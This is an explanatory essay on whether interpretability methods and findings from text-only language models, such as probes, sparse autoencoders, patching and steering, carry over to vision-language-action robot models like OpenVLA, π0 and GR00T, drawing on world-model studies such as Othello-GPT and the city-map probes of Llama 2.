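# Do interpretability findings from text-only language models transfer to agents that perceive and act?

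## What is being carried over, and to what kind of agent?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers developed most of its methods on large language models, which take in and produce text, and most of its conclusions are about these models. Since 2023, when Google presented RT-2, robotics laboratories have been building robot controllers out of language models. These controllers start from the language model's weights, so some of what researchers have learned about language models may still be true of them.

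An embodied agent senses its environment, acts in it, and then senses the result. Its body may be physical or simulated. Many recent robot controllers are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers make a VLA by taking a vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also accepts images, and training it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs movements. Other agents start from random weights and learn by reinforcement, which is trial and error guided by reward, usually in a simulated world. In both cases, the network that chooses the next action is called the policy. Many reinforcement-trained policies contain no language model, so they cannot inherit anything specific to one, though the methods and general findings might still apply.

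Researchers disagree on how much transfer to expect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) set out to show that vision-language-action models (VLAs) have many of the same internal features as language models, reasoning that they reuse the same pretrained networks. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues write that insights from language models "do not trivially transfer" because VLAs mix several kinds of input and output and often join two different kinds of network.

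### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at the word "it" can take up information about the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector at each position, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities for the next token, picks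 one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Llama 2, a language model from Meta, is a convenient example because it is part of OpenVLA, one of the robot models that interpretability researchers study most. *ROCKET* (2026) lists Llama 2's dimensions as 32 layers, 32 attention heads (parallel units that each move information differently), and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

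Those numbers, for a given input, layer and position, are the activations. A single activation rarely means much. Researchers usually assume that a property of the input, such as the text being in French, corresponds to a direction, called a feature, in the 4,096-dimensional space. Models appear to hold more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Because of this overlap, nobody can simply identify the features directly from the activations.

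### Five tools

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a known property from activations. The researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each one (object on the left, object on the right), fits the probe on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), which fits one regression for each dimension of a robot's movement, also deletes the direction the probe found and checks whether the behaviour changes.

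Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no list of properties in advance. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. In the standard form, which *Llama Scope* (2024) sets out, an encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, f(x) = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), where ReLU turns negative values into zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation, x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec. Training pushes x̂ towards x and penalises the use of many features at once. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. *RAVEL* (2024) describes an SAE on Llama 2 that represents a 4,096-number activation with 16,384 features. It points out that the features have no obvious meanings, so a person or another model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most and guess what they have in common. Swann and colleagues made their dictionary the same size as the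 activation (2,048 features for 2,048 numbers, with at most 100 active at a time) because many more features never became active in larger dictionaries.

Activation patching tests whether a model's internal activations causally affect its output. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe the procedure for a clean and a corrupted input that differ in one respect, such as "the left plate" and "the right plate". They run the model on both inputs and store the activations, then rerun the corrupted input with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the one from the clean run. The effect at that layer and position is M(corrupted run with the patch) − M(corrupted run), where M is some measure of the output. A large effect means that the patched activation carries information on which the output depends. Testing each layer and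 position requires a full extra run, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients but can over- or underestimate them.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs to change what it does. In its simplest form, the researcher picks a direction v and a strength α and replaces the activation y with y + α·v. The direction can come from an SAE, a probe, or the difference between two sets of activations. The best-known case in text is "Golden Gate Claude", for which Anthropic found a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its language models and used it to steer the model's replies towards the bridge.

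The logit lens is a shortcut for reading a middle layer. The researcher multiplies that layer's residual stream by the output matrix, as if the layer were the last, and gets a ranking of vocabulary items. When a model is asked for the capital of France, "Paris" may climb the ranking well before the final layer. The method works because the output vocabulary consists of words that people can read. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) stress in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that this condition does not hold for movements.

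### One step of a robot's control loop

A robot arm controlled by OpenVLA is given the instruction "put the bowl on the plate". At each step, the model receives that sentence and a single colour image. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), the model has no access to earlier images. Two pretrained vision networks convert patches of the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector maps these into the space of Llama 2's token vectors. The image patches then pass through Llama 2's 32 layers alongside the words. The model outputs seven action tokens. Three give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its rotation, and one says whether it opens or closes. *LLaDA-VLA* (2025) uses the same format. Software converts the tokens back into numbers, and the arm moves a little. The camera then takes a new image, in which the gripper is nearer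 the bowl, and the cycle repeats. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports about six cycles a second on one consumer graphics card.

An action token is a vocabulary item that stands for an interval of movement. OpenVLA takes the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training movements in each of the seven dimensions and divides it into 256 equal intervals. If that range runs from −2 to +2 centimetres along one axis, each interval is about 0.16 millimetres wide. Llama 2's vocabulary had only 100 free slots, so OpenVLA overwrites the 256 least-used items with action tokens. The model then predicts movements the same way it used to predict words, with the same training objective.

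π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, works differently. Its predecessor set the pattern: Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, joined a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, PaliGemma, to a separate network of 300 million parameters. The pretrained part is the backbone, and the added network, the action expert, turns the backbone's activations into movements. It produces a chunk of 50 consecutive actions in one go. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, kept this arrangement. Their model takes images from several cameras, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. It first writes a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert then generates the movements for it. Action tokens play a part here too, but only in training. The first stage of π0.5's training uses a compressed kind called FAST, which *10 Open Challenges Steering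 the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains as a frequency transform followed by the sort of compression that also builds text vocabularies.

The action expert generates movements by flow matching, a way of turning random noise into an action in several small steps. For training, take a real action x_1 from a recording, a random number x_0, and a time t between 0 and 1. Mix them:

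x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

The network receives x_t, t and the backbone's activations, and has to predict the velocity x_1 − x_0, the direction from the noise to the action. Suppose that the recorded action is a single number, 0.6, that the noise is −0.4 and that t is 0.25. Then x_t = 0.75·(−0.4) + 0.25·0.6 = −0.15, and the correct answer is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. When the robot is running there is no recorded action to look up. The expert starts from fresh noise, predicts a velocity, moves a tenth of the way along it and predicts again, ten times over. From −0.4, with a predicted velocity of 1.0 at each step, it arrives at 0.6. (Both Physical Intelligence papers print the target with the opposite sign, noise minus action. With the update rule in *π0*, which adds the prediction, that would lead away from the action. Wulff and Cangelosi give the version used above.)

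This is more complicated than predicting 0.6 directly, but it helps when the demonstrations contain more than one good action. If the demonstrators sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a network trained to minimise its average error on a single number learns to steer between the two, into the obstacle. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to different sides.

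NVIDIA's GR00T models for humanoid robots also pair a backbone with an action network that uses flow matching, but they connect the two differently from π0.5. In π0.5 the action expert attends to the backbone at every layer. In *GR00T N1* (2025) the action network receives the activations of one middle layer, the 12th, because the developers found that this made the robot both faster and more successful than using the last layer. Computation that would normally happen in the language model's later layers therefore cannot affect the robot's actions. GR00T N1.7, the version that Wulff and Cangelosi study, restricts the connection further, since by default only every fourth layer of its action network has access to the words of the instruction. Researchers therefore have to look in different places in different robots to find where an instruction takes effect.

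The action expert in π0.5 started with random weights, so it can't have inherited anything from a language model. If researchers find structures in it that are familiar from language models, the expert acquired them from robot data or through its connection to the backbone. Only the backbone can contain features that predate the retraining.

### What is different from text

A person cannot read a VLA's output. When a language model goes wrong, it usually produces a visibly wrong sentence, but in a VLA, a change of 0.02 in the third number of a movement could be noise or the start of a collision. Jin and colleagues observe that a meaningful outcome, such as a grasped cup, appears only after many correct steps in a row.

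An agent's errors also affect its later inputs. This is partly true of a language model, which continues from its own earlier words, but a robot's mistake changes the scene, and the next image may look like nothing in the training data. Swann and colleagues put the average length of a recording in LIBERO, a common set of simulated tasks, at about 160 time steps. If tampering with the activations caused an unrecoverable mistake in 1% of steps, only about one attempt in five would get through 160 steps. Real policies do recover from some mistakes. Black and colleagues kept lower-quality recordings in π0's first training stage because flawless demonstrations don't show how to correct a mistake.

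Robot data are scarce, because someone usually has to operate the robot to produce them. *OpenVLA* reports that the largest manipulation datasets in 2024 had 100,000 to 1 million examples. Its developers trained on 970,000 and went through them 27 times, where one or two passes are normal for text. The language and vision networks inside the model had probably learned from trillions of tokens. π0's developers had about 10,000 hours of recordings. *GR00T N1* describes robot data as "data islands", each for a different body, and its developers used generated video to expand 88 hours of their own recordings to 827. The shortage also affects interpretability tools such as SAEs, which learn from a model's activations. Swann and colleagues had orders of magnitude fewer activations than is usual in research on VLMs.

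Finally, testing an agent requires rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, in which each action changes what the agent senses next, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task. A researcher can check whether a steered language model talks about bridges by reading some replies, but checking whether a steered robot still works requires running it from start to finish many times. A true success rate of 90% measured over 50 rollouts has a binomial margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so detecting small effects takes many rollouts. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000. Even with that many, a success rate describes the whole system. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 105 papers on embodied agents in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, and they warn that better success after a change to the language part may come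 from better perception or broader robot data.

### LIBERO and DROID

Most interpretability experiments on VLAs run in LIBERO, where a simulated Franka arm moves objects such as bowls, mugs and food packets on tables and in kitchens, with one camera facing the table and one on the wrist. Four suites of ten tasks vary the spatial layout, the objects, the goal and the task length. A further 90 tasks bring the total to 130, and *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains on 50 demonstrations for each. A typical evaluation, such as the one in *Sparse-WAM* (2026), runs 50 rollouts on each of the 40 tasks in the four suites, for a total of 2,000. Strong models now succeed in nearly all rollouts. The memory-weaving model reaches 97.6% over the full 130 tasks, and on the four suites Jin and colleagues measured about 97% for π0.5 but 68% for OpenVLA. The test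 scenes closely resemble the training data, and moving an object can make these scores collapse.

DROID is a collection of recordings from real Franka robot arms in many different rooms. Swann and colleagues count 1,545 distinct tasks in it, compared with 130 in LIBERO. Its episodes also vary more in length and are longer on average, at 284 time steps compared with 162. A feature that seems to represent grasping in LIBERO may represent grasping only in a few familiar scenes, and DROID gives researchers far more chances to notice this.

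### Three senses of transfer

"Do the findings transfer?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

A tool transfers if the method gives valid results on the new kind of model. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* applies a technique from text models to OpenVLA and π0. The technique labels directions in the feed-forward layers by the vocabulary items closest to them. Some of these directions were associated with the speed and direction of movement, and activating them changed how the robot moved, both in LIBERO and on a physical arm. This change in movement is the evidence that the technique transfers, since it would produce labels whether or not they were valid.

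A finding transfers if the same kind of structure appears in the new model. Simple probes can read many properties from language models, which suggests that these models store them as directions. According to Swann and colleagues, Lu and others trained linear probes on OpenVLA that read object positions and actions with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Information therefore appears to be linearly readable in at least one vision-language-action model. This could be true even if OpenVLA had inherited none of its directions from a language model, and it doesn't show whether the policy uses the information the probes read.

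A feature transfers if a particular direction keeps its meaning and its effect after further training. This is the strongest of the three claims, and the one that matters to someone who hopes to find, say, a feature for danger in a language model and then monitor it in a robot. It is also close to the old philosophical dispute over grounding, which concerns what connects a word or an internal state to the things it is about, because a feature for "cup" learned from text alone would now have to pick out cups. The closest to a direct example is a study by Khan and colleagues, which Grant and colleagues summarise as using an SAE trained on text to steer the gripper of a VLA. The experiment indicates that an SAE trained on text can still be used to influence a robot's movements. But according to Swann and colleagues, the method can act on many of the SAE's features at once, and Khan and colleagues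 didn't analyse whether the individual features were interpretable. To show that one feature has kept its meaning, a researcher would have to follow the same direction from the text model into the robot and test what it does in both.

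## Do models trained only on text already represent the physical world?

A robot's backbone can inherit from a language model only what that model learned before it was given any camera images or movements. Researchers have found a fair amount of structure in text-only models that reflects the physical world, and they disagree mostly about how to interpret it. A model that predicts text well might have stored a vast number of facts about which words appear near which others, or it might contain something closer to a map, from which many of those facts follow. Researchers can rarely tell which from the model's output alone.

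### A board recovered from lists of moves

The cleanest experiment uses a board game instead of language. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and each new disc flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. A transcript is a list of squares, such as E6, and the model's vocabulary consists of the 60 squares on which a player can move. The model started from random weights, and nothing in its training data described the board, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four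 possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. Because a more flexible probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, where it got 26.2% wrong. The trained network, rather than the probe, had therefore computed most of the board state.

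To test whether the model used this board, the researchers changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, which cannot have appeared in training.

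The linear probes did poorly because researchers had labelled the discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, so the same black disc switches category at every turn. With these labels, a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black and white. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier, more elaborate method, leaving 0.10 errors on average. A failed probe may therefore only mean that the researcher described the property in the wrong terms. For example, a probe for "left side of the table" could miss a robot's feature for "left of the gripper".

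Nanda and colleagues also found that the model doesn't rely only on its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did. They suspect that the model uses simpler shortcuts when the board is nearly full, although editing its representation of the board still changed its moves in late positions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) still presents Othello as support for the idea that language models can learn a world model, which it defines as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves its structure. But Othello has 60 possible tokens and a state that follows exactly from the moves, while ordinary text is a much messier record of the world.

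### Cities and dates in Llama 2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether locations can be read from Llama 2's internal activations. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model the names of 39,585 places, took the residual stream at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear regression to latitude and longitude. On held-out names, the regression reached an R² of 0.91 for the largest version of the model, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It reached 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter version, the size used in OpenVLA. Linear regression also predicted the death years of historical figures, with an R² of 0.84 for the largest model, but reached only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

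Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out a weakness in this result. If Llama 2 had a separate feature for each country but no information about where the countries are, the regression could assign each feature its country's coordinates, producing a map that existed only in the probe. They therefore trained probes with one country left out entirely. Their error measure is the fraction of other places that the probe puts closer to a place's true location than it puts the place itself, so random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong position, which they considered weak evidence for a real map.

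They did not test how well the same regression works without a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) did, using static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers computed for each word from the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz represented each place by the average of the vectors in its name and obtained an R² between 0.50 and 0.59. His own probes of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached 0.87, close to the original result. Most of Llama 2's advantage came from getting the country right. A predictor that is given only the correct country and guesses the average position of the places in it reaches 0.96. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every representation he tested, including Llama 2's, did worse than guessing the average.

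Some of Llama 2's advantage also comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Static vectors computed for individual Wikipedia articles scored 0.79 for places and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama 2 on the same items.

I would not conclude from this that Llama 2 has no map, and neither does Barenholtz.

Barenholtz's data contain two signs of finer geography. Half of Llama 2's predictions fell within about 760 kilometres of the true location, compared with about 2,450 for the article vectors. And after he removed everything in the activations that a place's country could predict, a new probe still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the static vectors could account for, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. His results support his claim that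 accurate decoding alone cannot distinguish a model of the world from word associations.

Word associations contain a map because how often two place names occur together depends mostly on how far apart the places are. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows this pattern for both places and dates, and proves that it is enough for simple word-vector models to arrange cyclic times such as months in a circle, historical dates along a curved line, and places on a curved sheet. The predictions also held in large language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) recovered curved shapes of this kind for release dates and American places from Llama 2, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data.

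*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) finds chronological and spatial order by projecting the output vectors of embedding models, without training a probe. This makes it harder to argue that the order comes from training the probe. The method also works on recent models that are available only through a company's servers, whereas both sides of the dispute about the map have relied on Llama 2 and Pythia, released in 2023.

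### From readable to used

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that Llama 2 might not use the map their probes read, so they looked for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probes. When they fixed one such neuron at different values, the model's prediction for the decade of a famous song, film or book changed. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from that layer. Switching off a neuron associated with location made the model worse at completing phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in" with "Europe".

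These neurons affect some predictions about dates and places, but that does not show that the model uses a map. A test comparable to editing the Othello board would shift a city's representation along the latitude direction and check whether the model then gives the city a colder climate and different neighbours. Gurnee and Tegmark did not run that test. Barenholtz controls better for what the probes detect, but his comparison includes no interventions. Neither study therefore establishes both that the map goes beyond word associations and that the model uses it.

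The same question applies to the probes that read object positions from OpenVLA. For a robot, the equivalent of Barenholtz's control would be to fit the probe to something simpler than the policy's activations, such as the raw camera image or the time elapsed since the task began.

### Colours and pictures

Colour is a harder case for a text-only model, because people learn it by looking. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the representations of colour words in text models with a standard three-dimensional colour space. Li and colleagues describe the result for BERT, an early language model from Google, as a geometric connection between the two. Text therefore contains some information about which colours resemble each other. Abdou and colleagues do not expect a perfect match, because perception is only one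 of many influences on how people use colour words. The match is also a correlation, so it does not show whether the model uses the arrangement for anything.

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo and colleagues (2022) took a more direct approach by connecting a pretrained image network to a language model through a single linear layer. The layer, which they trained on image captions, turns the image network's output into vectors of the kind the language model normally receives for words. They hypothesized that the two networks' representations of concepts are equivalent up to a linear transformation. A linear layer can rotate, stretch and combine directions, but it can't carry out a complicated computation, so a correct caption would mean that most of the necessary structure was already in the two networks.

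However, CLIP, one of the image networks they used, was trained on images paired with text, so they expected it to be easier to connect to a language model. Success with CLIP would therefore be weaker evidence about what vision and text have in common than success with a network trained only on images. OpenVLA's projector also connects image networks to a language model, but its developers trained the language model itself on robot data, so its success is not a clean test either.

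### Do vision and language models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader proposal that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds of model increasingly represent the same items as similar. If the proposal is right, a robot's language model would already organise objects much as its vision network does.

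Their measure compares neighbours. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that two models count as aligned if they place the same items close together. In practice, a researcher takes a set of captioned pictures, gives the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and finds the k nearest neighbours of each item in both. The score is the average over all items i of

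|N_vision(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

where N(i) is the set of neighbours. If a photograph of a harbour and its caption have three of their ten nearest neighbours in common, that item scores 0.3. In a set of 1,000 items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. The two models can have different numbers of dimensions, because only the lists of neighbours matter.

The theory behind the hypothesis involves the same kind of statistics as the city maps. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains, Huh and colleagues describe a world model as a set of vectors whose dot products reproduce the pointwise mutual information of events:

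PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If two independent events each happen 10% of the time, they should coincide 1% of the time. If they actually coincide 5% of the time, that is five times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is log 5, about 1.6. Cups and saucers appear together in both photographs and sentences, so a vision model and a language model could arrange their representations of them similarly without sharing any training data.

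Several papers from 2026 dispute the evidence. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that part of the reported alignment may reflect a growing space of possible chance correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that better models are more similar only on the nearest-neighbour measure. This is a serious problem for a general claim about convergence, since a robust trend should appear on more than one measure.

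*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that representations from different sources align but rejects the Platonic interpretation, arguing that representations cannot converge on a probability distribution over events because such a distribution is not a representation. The more practical limitation for robotics is that agreement about which concepts are neighbours is coarse. A vision model and a language model can both place mugs near cups without either containing the information needed to pick up a mug by its handle.

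### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A model can also have a readable representation of its current state and still lack a consistent picture of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) begins by showing that predicting legal moves can require very little knowledge of a game's state. In its example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

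They propose two stricter tests. The first, compression, requires the model to allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state. The second, distinction, requires that when two sequences lead to different states, the model allows the continuations that tell those states apart. Both tests use only the model's outputs, so neither depends on a probe.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, using a street network with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of turns. The model trained on shortest routes did very well on the usual measures: nearly all its turns were legal, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time. But its compression score was 0.10, where a perfect model scores 1.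 When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. Replacing 10% of turns reduced the share to 6%.

A model trained on random walks through the city did much better. It scored 0.50 on compression and still produced valid routes 93% of the time when the researchers replaced half its turns. But the street map they reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets and flyovers. In Othello too, the model trained on random games passed their tests, whereas one trained on championship games failed them and broke down as soon as they forced it into unexpected moves. Li and colleagues' clean result may therefore depend partly on the random games they used. This is discouraging for robots trained on human demonstrations, which usually head straight for the goal and so resemble shortest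 routes more than random walks.

The same problem appeared in general-purpose language models. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning that it often treated two equivalent sets of clues differently. The highest compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. (This figure is from the paper's table, which contradicts the claim in its text that no model exceeded 40%.) These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Still, a language model can solve a puzzle or pass a probe test even if its model of the situation is incoherent.

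### Sensation and movement

Xu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared language models with human ratings of concepts and found the weakest match for sensory and motor properties, which matter most to a robot. One plausible explanation is that people often write about where Paris is but seldom describe how a paper cup feels when it starts to buckle. If so, more text of the same kind would help less with touch and movement than with geography.

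Language models can nevertheless learn much about how people talk about the body. Wicke (2023, *LMs stand their Ground*) asked models to interpret metaphors such as "she dances like a turtle" by choosing between dancing well and dancing poorly. For 1,438 phrases, he used human ratings, from 1 to 7, of how strongly the verb involves the body. Larger models did better when the verb involved the body more strongly, and his analysis indicated that word length, concreteness and the age at which people learn the word did not explain the effect.

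This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' result, because a model can interpret the metaphor from what people write about turtles and dancing, without representing any actual movement. A robot picking up an egg has to close its gripper by the right distance and with the right force, and neither study suggests that a language model could supply those numbers.

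## What changes inside a language model when it is trained to see and act?

Training on robot recordings changes the same weights that hold what a model learned from text and pictures. Structure from that earlier learning may survive, disappear, or stay in the weights without affecting what the robot does. The most direct test is to examine the same backbone before and after the training, which some researchers have done. Others examined only the finished robot model, which makes it hard to tell inherited structure from new.

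### Neurons that still correspond to words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues compared π0 with PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside it, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They looked at the feed-forward part of each layer, which consists of thousands of units called neurons. For an input x, neuron i has an activation f_i(x) that scales a fixed vector w_i, and the layer adds up the results:

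FFN(x) = Σ_i f_i(x)·w_i

The vectors w_i are part of the model's weights and do not depend on the input. They have the same number of dimensions as the residual stream, so a researcher can multiply one by the output matrix, as in the logit lens, to get a score for every item in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring items serve as the neuron's label. For one neuron in PaliGemma's 14th layer, they include "mouse", "keyboard" and the French "clavier", so this neuron pushes the output towards words for computer equipment. This method needs only the weights, whereas training an SAE also requires robot recordings.

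Häon and colleagues drew ten neurons at random from each of the 18 layers of PaliGemma and π0. They counted a neuron as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 items had something in common, and they separated patterns of meaning from superficial ones, such as words that start with the same three letters. Both kinds were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, although π0's robot training optimised only the movements it produced. The top items for one neuron in π0's 15th layer still include "tough", "strength" and "toughest". Another neuron, in the 18th layer, has a pattern with no obvious use in controlling a robot arm, since its top items include given names such as Javier and Felipe.

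With only 180 neurons sampled per model, a difference of up to about 10 percentage points in the overall rate could be chance, and ten neurons are too few to reveal much about a single layer. Comparing rates also can't show that any particular neuron kept its meaning, because a neuron for keyboards could have turned into one for cutlery without changing the total. Häon and colleagues warn that the meaning of these vectors can shift between models and tasks. Their result is therefore evidence that a finding transfers, but not that individual features do.

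Some neurons may have survived training because they were not used. If a neuron for first names is never active on robot recordings, training is unlikely to change it much. Disuse cannot explain every case, though, because activating neurons for words such as "slow" changed how the arm moved.

The same method shows where action tokens appear in the network. In both OpenVLA and π0 (apparently π0-FAST, a version that outputs action tokens instead of using an action expert), action tokens made up at least a few percent of the neurons' 100 top-scoring tokens in every layer, with the largest share in the last. Häon and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp boundary between layers that process the task and layers that compute the movement. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so OpenVLA's 256 action tokens would make up about 0.8% of these lists by chance. A few percent is more than that,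 but not overwhelmingly so. The paper's introduction also states that robot training rewired less than 25% of the neurons for predicting actions, but it doesn't explain what counts as rewired, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Developers usually train a robot model a second time, on recordings from the particular robot and tasks they need it for. Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST before and after such fine-tuning on DROID, this time using all the neurons. Nearly all the largest changes involved action tokens. Some became much more common among the top-scoring items and others much rarer, as one would expect if the model was specialising in one robot's movements. The 200 most frequent words in DROID's instructions became 1.2 times as common on average. Reading instructions may therefore help keep words in the network even though the robot never outputs any.

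### How far each layer moves

Grant and colleagues measured which layers change most when the output format changes. They gave the same images to OpenVLA and to OFT, a version of it fine-tuned to output continuous movements instead of action tokens. For each layer, they averaged each model's activations over 50 images per LIBERO suite and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The similarity was between 0.98 and 0.997 from layer 16 to layer 28 and fell to between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. OFT models trained on different suites were more alike, with similarities of at least 0.973 in the last layer, so the output format affected that layer more than the choice of tasks did.

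Two models could have the same average activation over 50 images yet respond quite differently to each one. Both of the models compared had also already been trained on robot data, so the comparison doesn't show what the first round of robot training did to Llama 2.

Two projects from 2026 have methods that avoid both problems. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of models that drive cars, compares each layer of a driving model with the same layer of the vision-language model from which it was made. *VLA-Trace* (2026) compares successive stages of a robot model's training, on both everyday photographs and LIBERO scenes, and treats image and text positions separately. Both use centred kernel alignment (CKA):

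CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X holds the first model's activations for one input, and the same row of Y holds the second model's, with the column averages subtracted from both matrices. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the inputs in the same way and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

A high CKA would not prove that a feature transfers. If training applied the same rotation to all of a layer's activations, their positions relative to one another would not change and CKA would stay at 1, but a probe fitted to the old model would point in the wrong direction in the new one. Researchers could check for this by applying the old probe or SAE to the new activations.

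### What robot training does to vision

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) tests whether OpenVLA can still use the visual knowledge of Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from. In the simulated tasks, a robot arm has to put a carrot on whichever board shows a named symbol, such as a yield sign. Prismatic can't move the arm, so it gets the starting image and has to say whether the symbol is there and whether it is on the left, in the centre or on the right.

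OpenVLA did much worse than Prismatic on most symbols. Its success rate was 0.24 on public information signs, against 0.62 for Prismatic. On weather symbols it was 0.32 against 0.62, on traffic signs 0.29 against 0.48, and on arrows 0.26 against 0.47. If there are three boards, as the possible answers suggest, OpenVLA's scores are no better than placing the carrot at random. Both models scored 0.69 on colours, and the difference between them on odd and even numbers was within the margin of error. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA lost whatever knowledge its robot recordings did not cover. Colours help a robot to find objects, while weather symbols hardly ever appear in the training data.

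Comparing a spoken answer with a physical action can mislead, because a robot could recognise a symbol and still fail to deliver the carrot. The researchers made this less likely by always using a familiar object in a position where the grasp succeeds, and the colour result confirms that OpenVLA can carry out the movement. But it may never have learned to treat a yield sign as a place to put things. The low scores therefore show that OpenVLA does not connect these symbols to its actions, but only suggest that it has stopped recognising them.

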